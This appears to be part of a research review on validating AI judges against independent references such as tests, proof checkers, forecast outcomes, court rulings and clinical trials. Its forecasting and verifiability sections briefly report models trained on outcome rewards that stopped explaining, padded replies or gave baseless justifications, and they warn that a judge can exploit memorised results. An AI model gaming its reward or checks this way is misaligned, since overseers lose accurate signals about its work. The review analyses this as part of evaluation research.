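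Dividing by 0.68 is the same as correcting a judge's score with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1, which assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted a tenth of the bad ones, a rate of 34% would be corrected to 41% instead of 50%, and the gap would be wider. The 68% is also uncertain by about 13 points either way because it is based on 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't include that uncertainty.

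The choice of reference can change how capable a model seems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve about half of the problems that take a person 50 minutes if a solution only had to pass the tests, but that time dropped to 8 minutes if maintainers had to accept it. METR also found that merge rates had risen more slowly than test scores, but considers the evidence for this weak. It doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because they had only one attempt, while human developers can revise a patch after a review.

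The maintainers rejected a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, which could count against them as a reference. Some of this may be inconsistency, but standards may also have changed since the merges. Many of the objections must have been minor, because the maintainers considered the average human patch 90% of the way to being acceptable. The tests accept every human patch, but this doesn't show that they are the better reference, because the developers wrote them to go with those patches.

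Disagreement among maintainers can't explain the whole gap. They merged between a third and a half of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. If they had rejected AI patches only as often as human ones, they would have rejected about half to two thirds as many as they did. The result was similar when METR counted a patch as good enough if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

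The reasons for rejection suggest two explanations for the rest. Some patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. These rejections don't contradict the test results, because the tests didn't measure style. In other cases, the maintainer wrote that the patch didn't solve the problem or broke something else. Since the patch had passed the tests, either the tests or the maintainer must be wrong about whether it works. An auditor can find out which by writing a test for the fault the maintainer describes.

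Individual reviewers' strictness also plays a part. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so it is unclear whether pytest's larger gap reflects higher project standards or just a stricter reviewer.

METR assumed that maintainers would also reject every patch that failed the tests. When it checked 27 problems, it found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI found that most of the 138 problems it audited were flawed. The findings may differ because OpenAI audited problems that a strong model kept failing, and because an unfair test changes the result only if the patch is otherwise good. METR's sample was also small and not random, and its result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

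Which reference is better depends on the judge's purpose. Good tests are the better reference for a judge that has to predict whether code works, and maintainers' objections can help to repair those tests. If the judge has to decide what a project should merge, auditing it against tests alone would make a lenient judge look accurate.

### Queries on ten databases

An exact check can reveal how often judges approve wrong work. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) used such a check for SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Six open models each wrote queries for 82 requests about an online shop, 492 queries in all. The researchers ran every query on ten databases with different contents and labelled it correct only if its results matched those of a human-written query on all ten. They used several databases because a wrong query can still return the right result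 on one. For example, a query that counts orders instead of customers gives the right number as long as nobody has ordered twice.

The same six models then judged the queries without seeing the results. Some passed nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best single judge had a Youden's J of just under 0.4, where 1 is perfect.

Ullah and Serwadda also tried juries that accept a query only if every member approves it. The best juries of two or three still passed nearly all the correct queries, but their J was only slightly higher, so they must have passed around half of the wrong ones. Three judges that each pass 60% of wrong queries would together pass only 22% if their errors were independent, so the judges probably overlook the same faults. Juries of four or five passed few wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones.

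Five of the six models answered almost all the requests correctly, so most of the wrong queries probably came from the sixth, Code Llama 34B. Code Llama had a J of about 0 when judging its own queries. The largest judge, gpt-oss-120b, had a J above 0.8 on the same queries, far higher than its J on all the queries together. As in Fiedler's experiments, a judge's error rates depended on which model's answers it checked.

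### True reasons, useless advice

An exact check can also show that someone has asked a judge the wrong question. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studies the explanations language models write when a rule system denies a request. In one example, a family applies for public housing in the United States, but its assets are above the limit and it owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. Gemma 4 12B explained that the assets were too high. This is true, but if the family reduces its assets below the limit and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home.

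The rules can run as a program, so Arunkumar could test whether an explanation is of any use. The program tries every other possible combination of values for the facts in the explanation and leaves everything else unchanged. If no combination leads to approval, acting on the explanation can't help. When a refusal has several separate reasons, an explanation passes only if it includes something from each.

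Three language models each judged 2,800 explanations of refusals that had several reasons. They gave each explanation two ratings from 1 to 5, one for whether the stated reasons were true and one for whether changing the facts mentioned would lead to approval. The last two columns of the table show how well each rating separated useful explanations from useless ones, measured by AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen useful explanation gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen useless one, with ties counting half. A rating that carries no information scores 0.5.

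| Judge | Explanations rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | "Are the reasons true?" | "Would acting on it work?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The judges passed almost every explanation, so their ratings for truth hardly tracked whether an explanation gave a real reason for the refusal (AUROC 0.54 to 0.56). The ratings' failure to track usefulness therefore can't be put down only to the fact that a true reason can be useless.

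GPT-6 Luna judged whether the advice would work nearly as well as the program did, but Qwen3.8 did not. All three had received the same prompt, and without the program an auditor would have had no labels to show which to trust.

The judges also rated each explanation's overall quality, and the other questions in the prompt affected these ratings. On a sample of 700 explanations, GPT-6 Luna's quality rating had an AUROC of 0.94 when it came after the question about acting on the advice, and 0.89 when it was the only question. An audit should therefore use the exact prompt that the judge will be given in practice.

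The check has two weaknesses. First, it relies on a language model to list the facts each explanation mentions, although a human reader's lists led to the same verdict in 95% of 200 cases. Second, it passes an explanation if some change to those facts would work, even if the explanation doesn't say which change. In a test with three models, between 59% and 64% of the explanations that passed contained advice that worked as written.

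### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics has the strictest check. An author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel verifies that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A persuasive style makes no difference. If the kernel accepts the proof and the author has added no extra assumptions, the theorem is true as written, barring an unlikely fault in the kernel.

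An auditor can use a formal proof checker to test a judge that marks proofs in ordinary language, but the checker's result can't be used directly as a label for the original proof. Someone first has to rewrite that proof in the formal language. If they repair a mistake while doing so, the theorem is true, but the original proof was still wrong and the judge was right to reject it. If the rewriting fails, the cause may be a gap that any mathematician could fill. To show that the claim is false, someone has to prove the opposite. Liu and colleagues left proofs out of their test set because marking them takes special tools or expert knowledge.

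The kernel also doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what its author intended, a limit that Yin concedes for formal checks in general. For example, a programmer might prove that the output of the function that removes repeated email addresses never contains the same address twice, but a function that always returns an empty list has this property too. The statement must also require that every address in the original list appears in the output and that the order stays the same. Even then it doesn't cover speed, so the slow answer A would pass.

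Mathematical statements can go wrong in less obvious ways. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another never gives a result below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A formula copied from a textbook may therefore mean something different in Lean, and the theorem may become false or much easier to prove. A statement can also contain contradictory conditions. For example, anything can be proved about a whole number that is both even and odd, because no such number exists.

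A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it relies on, and compare them with the intended claim. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, which may be thousands of times longer. But the reader must know the subject well enough to notice a missing condition, so an audit of an AI judge that does this reading needs experts to supply the labels.

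## Outcomes that arrive later

A proof checker can check a proof in seconds, but no program can check today whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June. An auditor willing to wait until then can use the outcome as a reference.

Suppose a judge rates two analysts' arguments about whether a central bank will cut rates by the end of June. The auditor stores the ratings with their date, waits until the end of June, and records what the bank did. Forecasters then call the question resolved. After many questions, the auditor can work out how often the judge gave the higher rating to the more accurate analyst, or how strongly its ratings correlate with accuracy. The same procedure works for plans and research ideas if someone carries them out.

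The bank's decision doesn't depend on what a language model thought of an argument about it, so it is about as independent as a reference can be. But it shows only what happened, and good forecasters often predict outcomes that don't occur.

### The Brier score

Forecasters usually give probabilities, and the auditor needs a way to mark a forecast of 70% when the event either happens or doesn't. The most common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

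Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Squaring the difference rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that the chance is q but reports p, the score she should expect is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Her report has no effect on the first term, and the second is zero only if she reports what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not proper, because it rewards exaggeration. If she believes the chance is 70%, she would expect an average error of 0.42 by reporting 70% and 0.30 by reporting 100%.

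Marking forecasts only as right or wrong has a similar fault. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event with a 60% chance, which Alice forecasts at 60% and Bob at 100%. Both expect the event to happen, so they are right equally often, but Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40.

### How luck hides the better forecast

Now suppose the true chance is 0.7. Forecaster A says 0.7 and forecaster B says 0.6. If the event happens, A scores 0.09 and B scores 0.16. If it doesn't, A scores 0.49 and B scores 0.36. The worse forecast therefore gets the better score 30% of the time, so a judge that always correctly prefers A's forecast will look wrong on 30% of the events.

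On average, A's score is better by 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01. The standard deviation of this gap across events is about 0.092, nine times as large. Averaging over n independent events divides the standard deviation by √n, so the expected gap reaches two standard errors after roughly 340 events. Larger differences between forecasts take far fewer events to detect. If B had said 0.4, about 37 would be enough.

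But the events have to be independent, and 340 questions about one election may all depend on the same late swing. The formula for a panel's effective votes applies here too, with φ as the correlation between the score gaps on any two questions. If φ is just 0.01, 340 questions are equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and no number of questions is equivalent to more than 100.

Luck also keeps correlations low, so a weak correlation with single outcomes doesn't prove that a judge is weak. Suppose half of all forecasters are like A and half like B, the crowd's forecast is 0.65, and the auditor measures accuracy as the improvement on the crowd's Brier score. Even a judge that identified every forecaster's type correctly would have a correlation of only 0.11 with accuracy on single events. If the auditor averaged each forecaster's results over 100 independent events, the correlation would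 rise to 0.74.

### Written reasons in a forecasting tournament

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, tested whether the quality of forecasters' written reasons predicts the accuracy of their forecasts. They used a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, in which participants gave probabilities for political and economic events and could explain their reasoning. GPT-4o read 55,463 forecasts with their reasons and marked each from 0 to 2 on 60 patterns, such as statistical reasoning, extreme confidence and oversimplification. A statistical model then combined the marks into one score, with weights fitted to predict accuracy.

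This reasoning score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast, measured against the median of the 11 forecasts before it. Among people who had explained their forecasts on at least ten questions in a season, average reasoning score correlated at 0.51 with accuracy.

Karvetski and colleagues attribute the difference to luck, which averages out over many forecasts. Averaging also removes noise from the reasoning scores, and the averaged scores may partly reflect general diligence, since people who write careful reasons may also follow the news more closely. The 0.51 is therefore good evidence that the score can be used to identify good forecasters, but weaker evidence that it can be used to decide which of one person's arguments to trust. A track record is a better way to identify good forecasters. In a comparison across seasons, the previous season's accuracy correlated at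 0.70 with the current season's, compared with 0.55 for the reasoning score.

The score was more useful for spotting bad reasoning than for finding the best. Forecasts in the lowest ninth of reasoning scores were worse than the crowd by 0.13 Brier points on average, and those in the third-lowest ninth by 0.04. Above that, accuracy improved only slightly. A judge like this could screen out weak arguments but would be poor at choosing among decent ones.

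GPT-4o's own opinion of the reasoning played little part in this, because it marked the patterns and past outcomes determined how much each one counted. A judge that rates how good an argument is might weight the patterns differently, as people did. In the last season, other participants had rated how useful 5,190 of the written reasons were. Their average ratings correlated 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the reasoning score on the same items. The raters favored longer reasons, and their ratings correlated 0.62 with the square root of the word count, but this measure of length was almost unrelated to accuracy.

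The comparison is somewhat unfair to the raters. They saw only the written reasons, while GPT-4o also saw the probability, and one of the most heavily weighted patterns was whether the reasons matched the probability. The raters also followed a fixed checklist whose weights nobody had adjusted to fit earlier results.

GPT-4o's training data may also have included the outcomes of the events of 2011 to 2015. Karvetski and colleagues applied the same weights to 42,809 forecasts from another study, on questions that resolved in summer 2025, long after that training data ended. The correlation for single forecasts was 0.16, so memory can't explain much of the original result. People's ratings did slightly better this time, at 0.19, perhaps because they had rated how much the reasons helped them update their own forecasts. At the forecaster level, the reasoning score still correlated more strongly,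 at 0.46 against 0.33.

### Prophet Arena

Yang and colleagues run Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which AI models forecast events from Kalshi, a market where people bet on what will happen. The models answer before the outcomes are known, so they can't have seen the results in training. For a sample of 100 events, a language model also judged the forecasters' reasoning on five criteria, including how well they combined the evidence and whether the forecast followed from the argument.

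| Model | Average reasoning score (1 to 5) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.88 | 0.184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 0.197 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 0.194 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 0.219 |

The Brier scores cover 1,367 events, about three quarters of them in sports. GPT-5 ranks first and Llama 4 Scout last in both columns, but Gemini 2.5 Flash is second for reasoning and fourth for accuracy. The rank correlation is 0.7. With five models, a random order would produce a correlation at least that high about 12% of the time.

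Accuracy on this benchmark is also a doubtful measure of reasoning, because the models received the current market prices with each question. A model that copied the price would have had a Brier score of 0.187, behind only GPT-5, without any reasoning. So the judge may have been right about Gemini's arguments even though Gemini's forecasts were worse than Grok's.

To validate the judge, Yang and colleagues had people score 170 of the forecasts using the same criteria, and their average scores differed from the judge's by less than half a point. A more direct test would check whether forecasts with higher reasoning scores beat the market price more often.

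### Twenty-two court cases

In the tournament, forecasts backed by good reasons tended to be somewhat more accurate. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, found almost no such link in law. They had GPT-5.4 predict how the European Court of Human Rights would rule on complaints about freedom of expression, and explain its predictions. Three law students compared each explanation with the Court's own reasoning and rated from 1 to 5 how fully it covered each step of the legal test. Across 60 explanations from 22 cases, the ratings correlated at 0.08 with whether the prediction matched the ruling. The average rating was 4.27 for right predictions and 4.20 for wrong ones.

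The sample is too small to support Raina and colleagues' conclusion that the quality of the reasoning carries essentially no signal about the prediction. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.18 to 0.33, which includes the 0.19 from the tournament, and it should be wider because several explanations concern the same case. The students also gave mostly ratings near the top of the scale and otherwise hardly agreed, so the study could easily have missed a real connection.

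The Court found a violation in 77% of the cases. Someone who predicted a violation every time would have done as well as GPT-5.4 did with two of its three prompts, and would have got one fewer case right than it did with the third. A correct prediction here is therefore weak evidence of legal understanding. An audit would do better to use cases split more evenly between violation and no violation.

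The students had the Court's reasoning in front of them, so the study doesn't test whether a reader can recognize a correct prediction in advance. It doesn't directly test AI judges against the rulings either, because the 0.08 comes from the students' ratings. Three AI judges also rated the explanations. They agreed with one another much more than the students did (an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09), but their correlations with the students' average were only 0.16 to 0.33.

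A ruling is also less independent than an earthquake, because it is the verdict of a panel of experts. It settles what the Court decided, but an AI judge asked what the law requires might be right to disagree with the Court.

### Experts who predict experiments

Outcomes can also show whether experts are a good enough reference for an audit. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers, removed the results, and asked which idea had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. For 45 language-research pairs that they describe as challenging, five researchers who knew the topic voted on each pair. The majority vote was right on 48.9% of them. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to search older papers was right on 64.4%.

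An auditor who used these experts' votes as the reference would learn nothing, because even a perfect judge would agree with them only about half the time. The auditor might have missed this problem, because the experts seemed to agree with each other fairly often. On average, an expert's vote matched the majority 75.1% of the time. But five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time, since each person's toss counts towards it.

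The system's lead over the experts is uncertain. It got 29 pairs right and they got 22, a gap of about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two results as separate samples. Combining the best expert on each topic gives 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues picked those experts by their results on the same pairs, so part of that figure is luck. The system's 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs can't be luck, though no experts attempted that set. Models of the time that weren't trained for the task, such as o3, were right on about half.

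The labels come from published papers, whose authors generally hope their new method will win. A system could exploit this by always choosing the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that their system's accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer, although the system slightly favored longer descriptions. On 33 pairs from unpublished projects, it got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

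Skill learned from outcomes may not carry over to other fields. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small model on similar pairs from language research. It reached 77.1% on new pairs from that field, while GPT-5 reached 61.1%. On more recent benchmarks from other fields, such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties, each model scored about 46%. Chance is 25%, because a model has to choose correctly with the pair shown in both orders. An auditor who had tested the small model only on language research would have expected it to beat GPT-5 in other fields too.

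### Forty-three ideas, before and after

Experts can also be wrong about a whole class of work. In an earlier study, reviewers rated research ideas from people and from an AI system, and preferred the AI's. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then had 43 researchers carry out one idea each, which took an average of 103 hours per idea. Fifty-eight reviewers rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average effectiveness score of the 24 AI ideas fell from an expected 6.00 to 4.13. For the 19 human ideas, it went from 4.83 to 4.78.

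An AI judge that rated AI ideas as highly as the first reviewers did would have passed an audit against their ratings. The finished projects show that those ratings were too high, but not that the AI ideas were worse than the human ones, because the final gap between the two groups could be due to chance.

The average for human ideas stayed steady, so the reviewers got it about right, but they could not tell which of those ideas would work. The correlation between an idea's effectiveness rating before and after was only 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas. With so few projects, the true correlation could still be moderate.

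Reviewers also gave the final scores, this time with access to the results and the code, so these scores were judgments rather than raw outcomes. Reviewers rated effectiveness by how the method had performed against established alternatives, so those scores should stay fairly close to the measurements. Scores for excitement leave more room for taste. The second group of reviewers also criticized problems that the first group could hardly have seen, such as missing comparisons, and the researcher who ran the project may be responsible for some of them. For six AI ideas, the researchers had replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but excluding those six didn't change the main result.

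Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics, which is rare. Normally, outcomes exist only for the ideas that someone chose to pursue. A laboratory that tests only the ideas its judge approves will learn how many of those fail, but not how many good ideas the judge rejected. To estimate the judge's sensitivity, it must also test a random sample of the rejected ideas.

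Sometimes the person who acted also reports the result. *Edustories* (Štefánik, Nehyba and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,492 accounts by Czech trainee teachers of a pupil's difficult behavior, what the trainee did about it and how it turned out. Education experts sorted the outcomes into failure, short-term success and long-term success. On 310 of the cases, the best of five other experts predicted the category 64% of the time and the best of six open language models 58%. But the experts who assigned the labels had only the trainee's account, and a trainee who believes that a talk with a pupil worked will probably describe it as a success, so the labels mix what happened with the trainee's opinion of it.

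### When the judge may know the result

Waiting for outcomes is slow. Each of the 43 researchers had three months, and by the time a forecast for next year resolves, the developer may have replaced the judge. Auditors can avoid the wait by backtesting, which means using questions that have already resolved. But a judge that remembers the results from its training data can give higher ratings to the arguments that turned out right, and its ratings would look the same as those of a judge with insight.

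Using recent events reduces the danger but may not remove it. Raina and colleagues chose recent cases because they had found that models memorize well-known ones, but roughly half of their cases may still fall within the period GPT-5.4's training data covers. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends strict cutoff dates for the training data, a gap between training and test periods, and explanations that cite only evidence published before the decision.

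The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a dataset of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One of them asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. A "no" could not be final until 2036, so the question can be in the dataset only if the answer is yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of those in another dataset are trivial for a similar reason. The remedy is to pick the questions first and keep those that remain open, or to use only questions whose closing date falls inside the chosen period.

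Search tools can leak outcomes too, even if they return only pages from before a given date, because later news can affect how they rank those pages. In one of the paper's examples, a search returned an article about how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of the events of January 6, 2021.

Even when the outcome is known, the label may depend on a language model. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses one to match free-text forecasts to the correct answers, for example "the FBI" to "Federal Bureau of Investigation", and describes it as reliable. That is plausible for abbreviations, but for vaguer answers the auditor should have a person check a sample, or ask only questions with a fixed set of answers.

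### Good arguments for wrong predictions

Even without these problems, a judge may have been right to rate an argument highly when its prediction turns out false. If an excellent argument correctly puts the chance of an event at 70%, the event will still fail to happen three times in ten.

The forecaster may also have lacked a decisive fact. In one of the court cases, about printed material sent to a prisoner in Turkey, GPT-5.4 argued that the restriction probably had no proper legal basis. The Court accepted that it had one because neither side disputed the point in its submissions, which GPT-5.4 had not received. Raina and colleagues also found faults in GPT-5.4's argument, including its reliance on a lower court's decision that a higher court had overturned. Someone had to read the argument, not just the ruling, to distinguish those faults from the effect of the missing information.

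Bad reasoning can also lead to correct predictions. Mule and colleagues trained some of their models with rewards for correct predictions and correctly formatted replies, hoping that sound explanations would follow. One model stopped explaining its choices. When the researchers penalized short replies, it repeated the same three or four sentences before each answer. Another justified its choices by saying that an idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. Both types of model correctly predicted more than 70% of the results in language research. An audit against outcomes would therefore rank them above GPT-5, even though a researcher could learn nothing from their explanations.

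## Which domains have an independent reference

Engineers who train language models often divide tasks into verifiable and non-verifiable ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as verifiable, because a program can check the result. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) gives aesthetics and creativity as examples of non-verifiable tasks. The division is useful for training, which needs enormous numbers of quick scores, but it is too coarse for an audit. A forecast fits neither group because it can't be checked until the outcome is known, and a medical answer belongs partly to both.

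### Three questions about a domain

An auditor can find out what a domain offers by asking:

1. Is there a fact that does not depend on what the raters think?
2. Can someone observe it in time to be of use?
3. Can someone observe it without relying on the judge or on models like it?

Facts about people's attitudes can pass the first test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of a diamond that is made of carbon and worth $1,000. Everyone could be wrong about the carbon, but the price would change if everyone thought the diamond was worth more. Three appraisers could still all misjudge the price, because it depends on the market's attitudes rather than theirs. An auditor can use either fact as a reference, since the raters could all be wrong about it.

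Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists properties that make it easy to train AI on a task, including that a solution can be checked in seconds. A diet of only bison and broccoli, by contrast, is easy to propose but would take years to evaluate. An audit may need only a few hundred labels, so the auditor can wait weeks or months for them, as long as the audit finishes before the developer replaces the judge.

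Wei's list also requires that everyone agree on what a good solution is. Agreement is not enough for an audit, because raters can agree and be wrong. The list also doesn't cover who does the checking. *VerifyBench* (2025) reports that developers have turned to language models as checkers because fixed rules often reject correct answers. A label from such a checker may not be independent of the judge being audited, even though the fact it is meant to record is.

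### Nine domains

| Domain | Is there a fact beyond raters' opinions? | In time? | Without AI models? | Best available reference | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | Yes | Yes, for final answers and formal proofs | Answer key or proof checker | Whether an informal proof is sound and clear |
| Code | Yes, for whether it works | Yes | Yes | Tests that engineers have reviewed | Readability, and faults that no test covers |
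| Factual questions | Yes | Usually | Yes, if people match the wording | Original documents and databases | Relevance, emphasis and omissions |
| Forecasting | Yes | Only for short-range questions | Yes | Outcomes of many separate questions | Whether the reasoning was good |
| Medicine | Yes, for doses and recovery | Doses now, recovery later | Yes | Drug labels and randomized trials | Rare harms, tone, the right amount of caution |
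| Law | Yes, for sources and rulings | Sources now, rulings later | Yes | Statutes, case reports and rulings | The quality of an argument, and whether the court was right |
| Mental-health support | Yes, for how people fare | After months | Yes | Symptom scores in randomized trials | The effect of a single reply, and rare crises |
| Creative writing | Yes, for what readers like; disputed for merit | Yes | Yes | Choices of the intended readers | Whether their taste is good |
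| Moral judgement | Yes, for what people accept; disputed for what is right | Yes, for what people accept | Yes | Surveys of a population | Whether the population is right |

Mathematics and code have the best references, but even there a proof checker can't verify that someone stated the right theorem, and passing tests doesn't show that maintainers would want the code. In forecasting, the main drawback is having to wait for the outcome.

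Answers to factual questions can be checked by a model or by a person with the original document. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact checker built on GPT-4o mini that finds the factual differences between two answers and collects evidence about them. On the knowledge questions in JudgeBench, the system picked the right answer 68.2% of the time when the checker used only the model's memory, and 60.7% when it used Google. Peng and colleagues suspect that the search results contained noise. This result is a reason to leave out the search engine in training, but doing so would be the wrong choice for an audit, because a model's memory probably contains some of the same misconceptions as the judge's. A person with the original document is slower but more likely to be independent of the judge.

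In law, a clerk can quickly check whether a cited case exists and contains the quoted passage. Court rulings come later, and only for disputes that reach court. In a hard case, the ruling may settle what the law is, so there may have been no earlier fact for an AI judge to get right.

No biological test can show whether a reply to a distressed person was good, as Jafari and colleagues point out. Clinicians rely on people's own reports, such as the PHQ-9 questionnaire for depression, and rarely treat any single report as definitive. The effects also unfold over months, and a reply that helps one person may harm another. A trial that randomly assigns people to two chatbots could show which group felt better after six months, but not which of several hundred replies helped. It could therefore serve as a reference for a judge that ranks chatbots, but not for one that scores replies. For single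 replies, the auditor has only clinicians, who may disagree as widely as the three psychiatrists did.

An auditor can check some features of creative writing, such as whether a sonnet has fourteen lines. An auditor can also find out what the intended readers prefer. Specialists disagree about whether there is a further fact about merit. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) surveyed 1,785 philosophers, of whom 43.5% accepted or leaned towards the view that aesthetic value is objective and 40.6% the view that it is subjective.

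### Splitting a medical answer

Suppose a man who takes ramipril for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether he can use ibuprofen for back pain. The chatbot gives a daily limit, warns that the two drugs together can strain the kidneys, predicts that the pain will ease within a few weeks, and reassures him. An AI judge gives the answer 8 out of 10, but no single reference can show whether that score is right.

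A pharmacist can compare the daily limit and the warning with the drug labels in a few minutes. The labels reflect what regulators concluded from earlier trials, so this check tests whether the answer matches the official advice, not whether the dose is ideal for this man.

A patient with back pain recovers weeks after getting an answer, and his recovery alone is weak evidence that the answer helped, because most back pain improves anyway. To learn whether answers of this kind help, someone would have to compare many patients who received different advice.

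Tone and caution remain matters of judgment. The man can say whether he felt reassured but may not know whether he should have been. One doctor might want the kidney warning in the first sentence, while another might worry that putting it there would frighten him into enduring the pain.

An audit of this judge therefore needs a separate verdict on each part. If the judge will be giving overall scores in practice, the auditor also has to check how it combines the parts. Peng and colleagues' system does the combining with a simple sum:

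total score = preference score + factual check + check of explicit instructions

The preference score comes from an ordinary reward model. For instructions such as a word limit, a language model writes a short program to test the answer. Across three benchmarks, the system picked the better answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the reward model alone, so splitting helped. But if the scores are simply added, a high enough preference score can outweigh an error such as a wrong dose. Tan and colleagues avoid this by considering style only after correctness.

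### When the audit covers only the easy part

Checking the dose in a medical answer costs far less than assembling a panel to judge its tone. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) puts the cost of an automatic check at a fraction of a cent and the time at a few milliseconds. An auditor with a small budget may therefore check only doses and report the result as the judge's accuracy on medical answers as a whole.

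Suppose 100 answers are bad, 20 because of a wrong dose and 80 because of a missing warning or unjustified confidence. The judge rejects 19 of the 20 answers with a wrong dose and 40 of the other 80. An audit that checks only doses would measure the judge's specificity as 95%, but its specificity on all the bad answers is 59%.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models by reinforcement learning, warns that a task can be verifiable and still easy to exploit, because passing the check is not the same as meeting the goal. It describes the gap between the two as small for exact answers in mathematics and large for search behavior. For example, a program can confirm that an answer links to a source, but the source may not support the claim.

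The gap is likely to grow if developers train on the same check. Wei observes that people have optimized almost anything they could measure. Chatbots trained on dose checks will make fewer dosing errors, so a larger share of their remaining errors will be of kinds the audit doesn't check. The judge could then still score 95% on the audit while becoming less useful.

An auditor can estimate how much the automatic check misses by having clinicians read a random sample of the answers that passed it. If they reject 3 in 100, the check covers most of what matters. If they reject 30 in 100, the audit should report accuracy only on doses, not on medical answers in general.

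### Fewer errors, similar outcomes

Medical outcomes also don't always match experts' verdicts. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a tool that warned them about possible mistakes during a visit. Independent physicians who rated the visit records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. When the clinics called patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

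Agweyu and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomized trial in the same network, described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that clinicians made better decisions with the tool but patient outcomes did not change significantly. According to ReachMD, a medical news site, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it.

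When expert judgments and outcomes disagree, auditors can follow one of two opposing rules. If they trust the outcome over the experts, they must conclude that the physicians in the earlier study overrated the tool. If they let experts decide how much weight the outcome deserves, 14-day failures are too crude a measure to justify overruling the physicians.

The expert has a good case here, because failures were so rare that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. With about 4,850 patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 0.4 points in the tool's favor to 0.8 points against it, and it would be wider if it accounted for similarities among patients of the same clinician. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that detecting a modest gain would take more than 100,000 patients. The outcome also omits some benefits. Korom and colleagues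 show a case in which a warning led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic. That patient would probably have recovered either way, but fewer needless antibiotics mean fewer side effects and less resistance. The outcome also depended partly on expert opinion, because experts decided which events counted as treatment failures.

The physicians rated visits from the clinicians' notes, and the tool also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some visits may have looked better without being better. GPT-4.1's ratings of the same study showed larger improvements than the physicians' ratings, with 19% fewer diagnostic errors and 22% fewer treatment errors. One possible explanation is that the tool ran on GPT-4o, and two models from the same company may classify errors similarly. Another is that GPT-4.1 rated more consistently, since random mistakes by the physicians would have shrunk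 the difference they measured. An auditor can't tell from these figures which explanation is right.

Outcomes should take priority over expert opinion when the judge's task is to predict those outcomes and there are enough cases to average out luck. This applies to judges that make forecasts and to those that flag people at risk of suicide. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' predictions of suicide risk were only marginally better than chance, so a panel's opinion is a poor reason to disregard a long record of outcomes.

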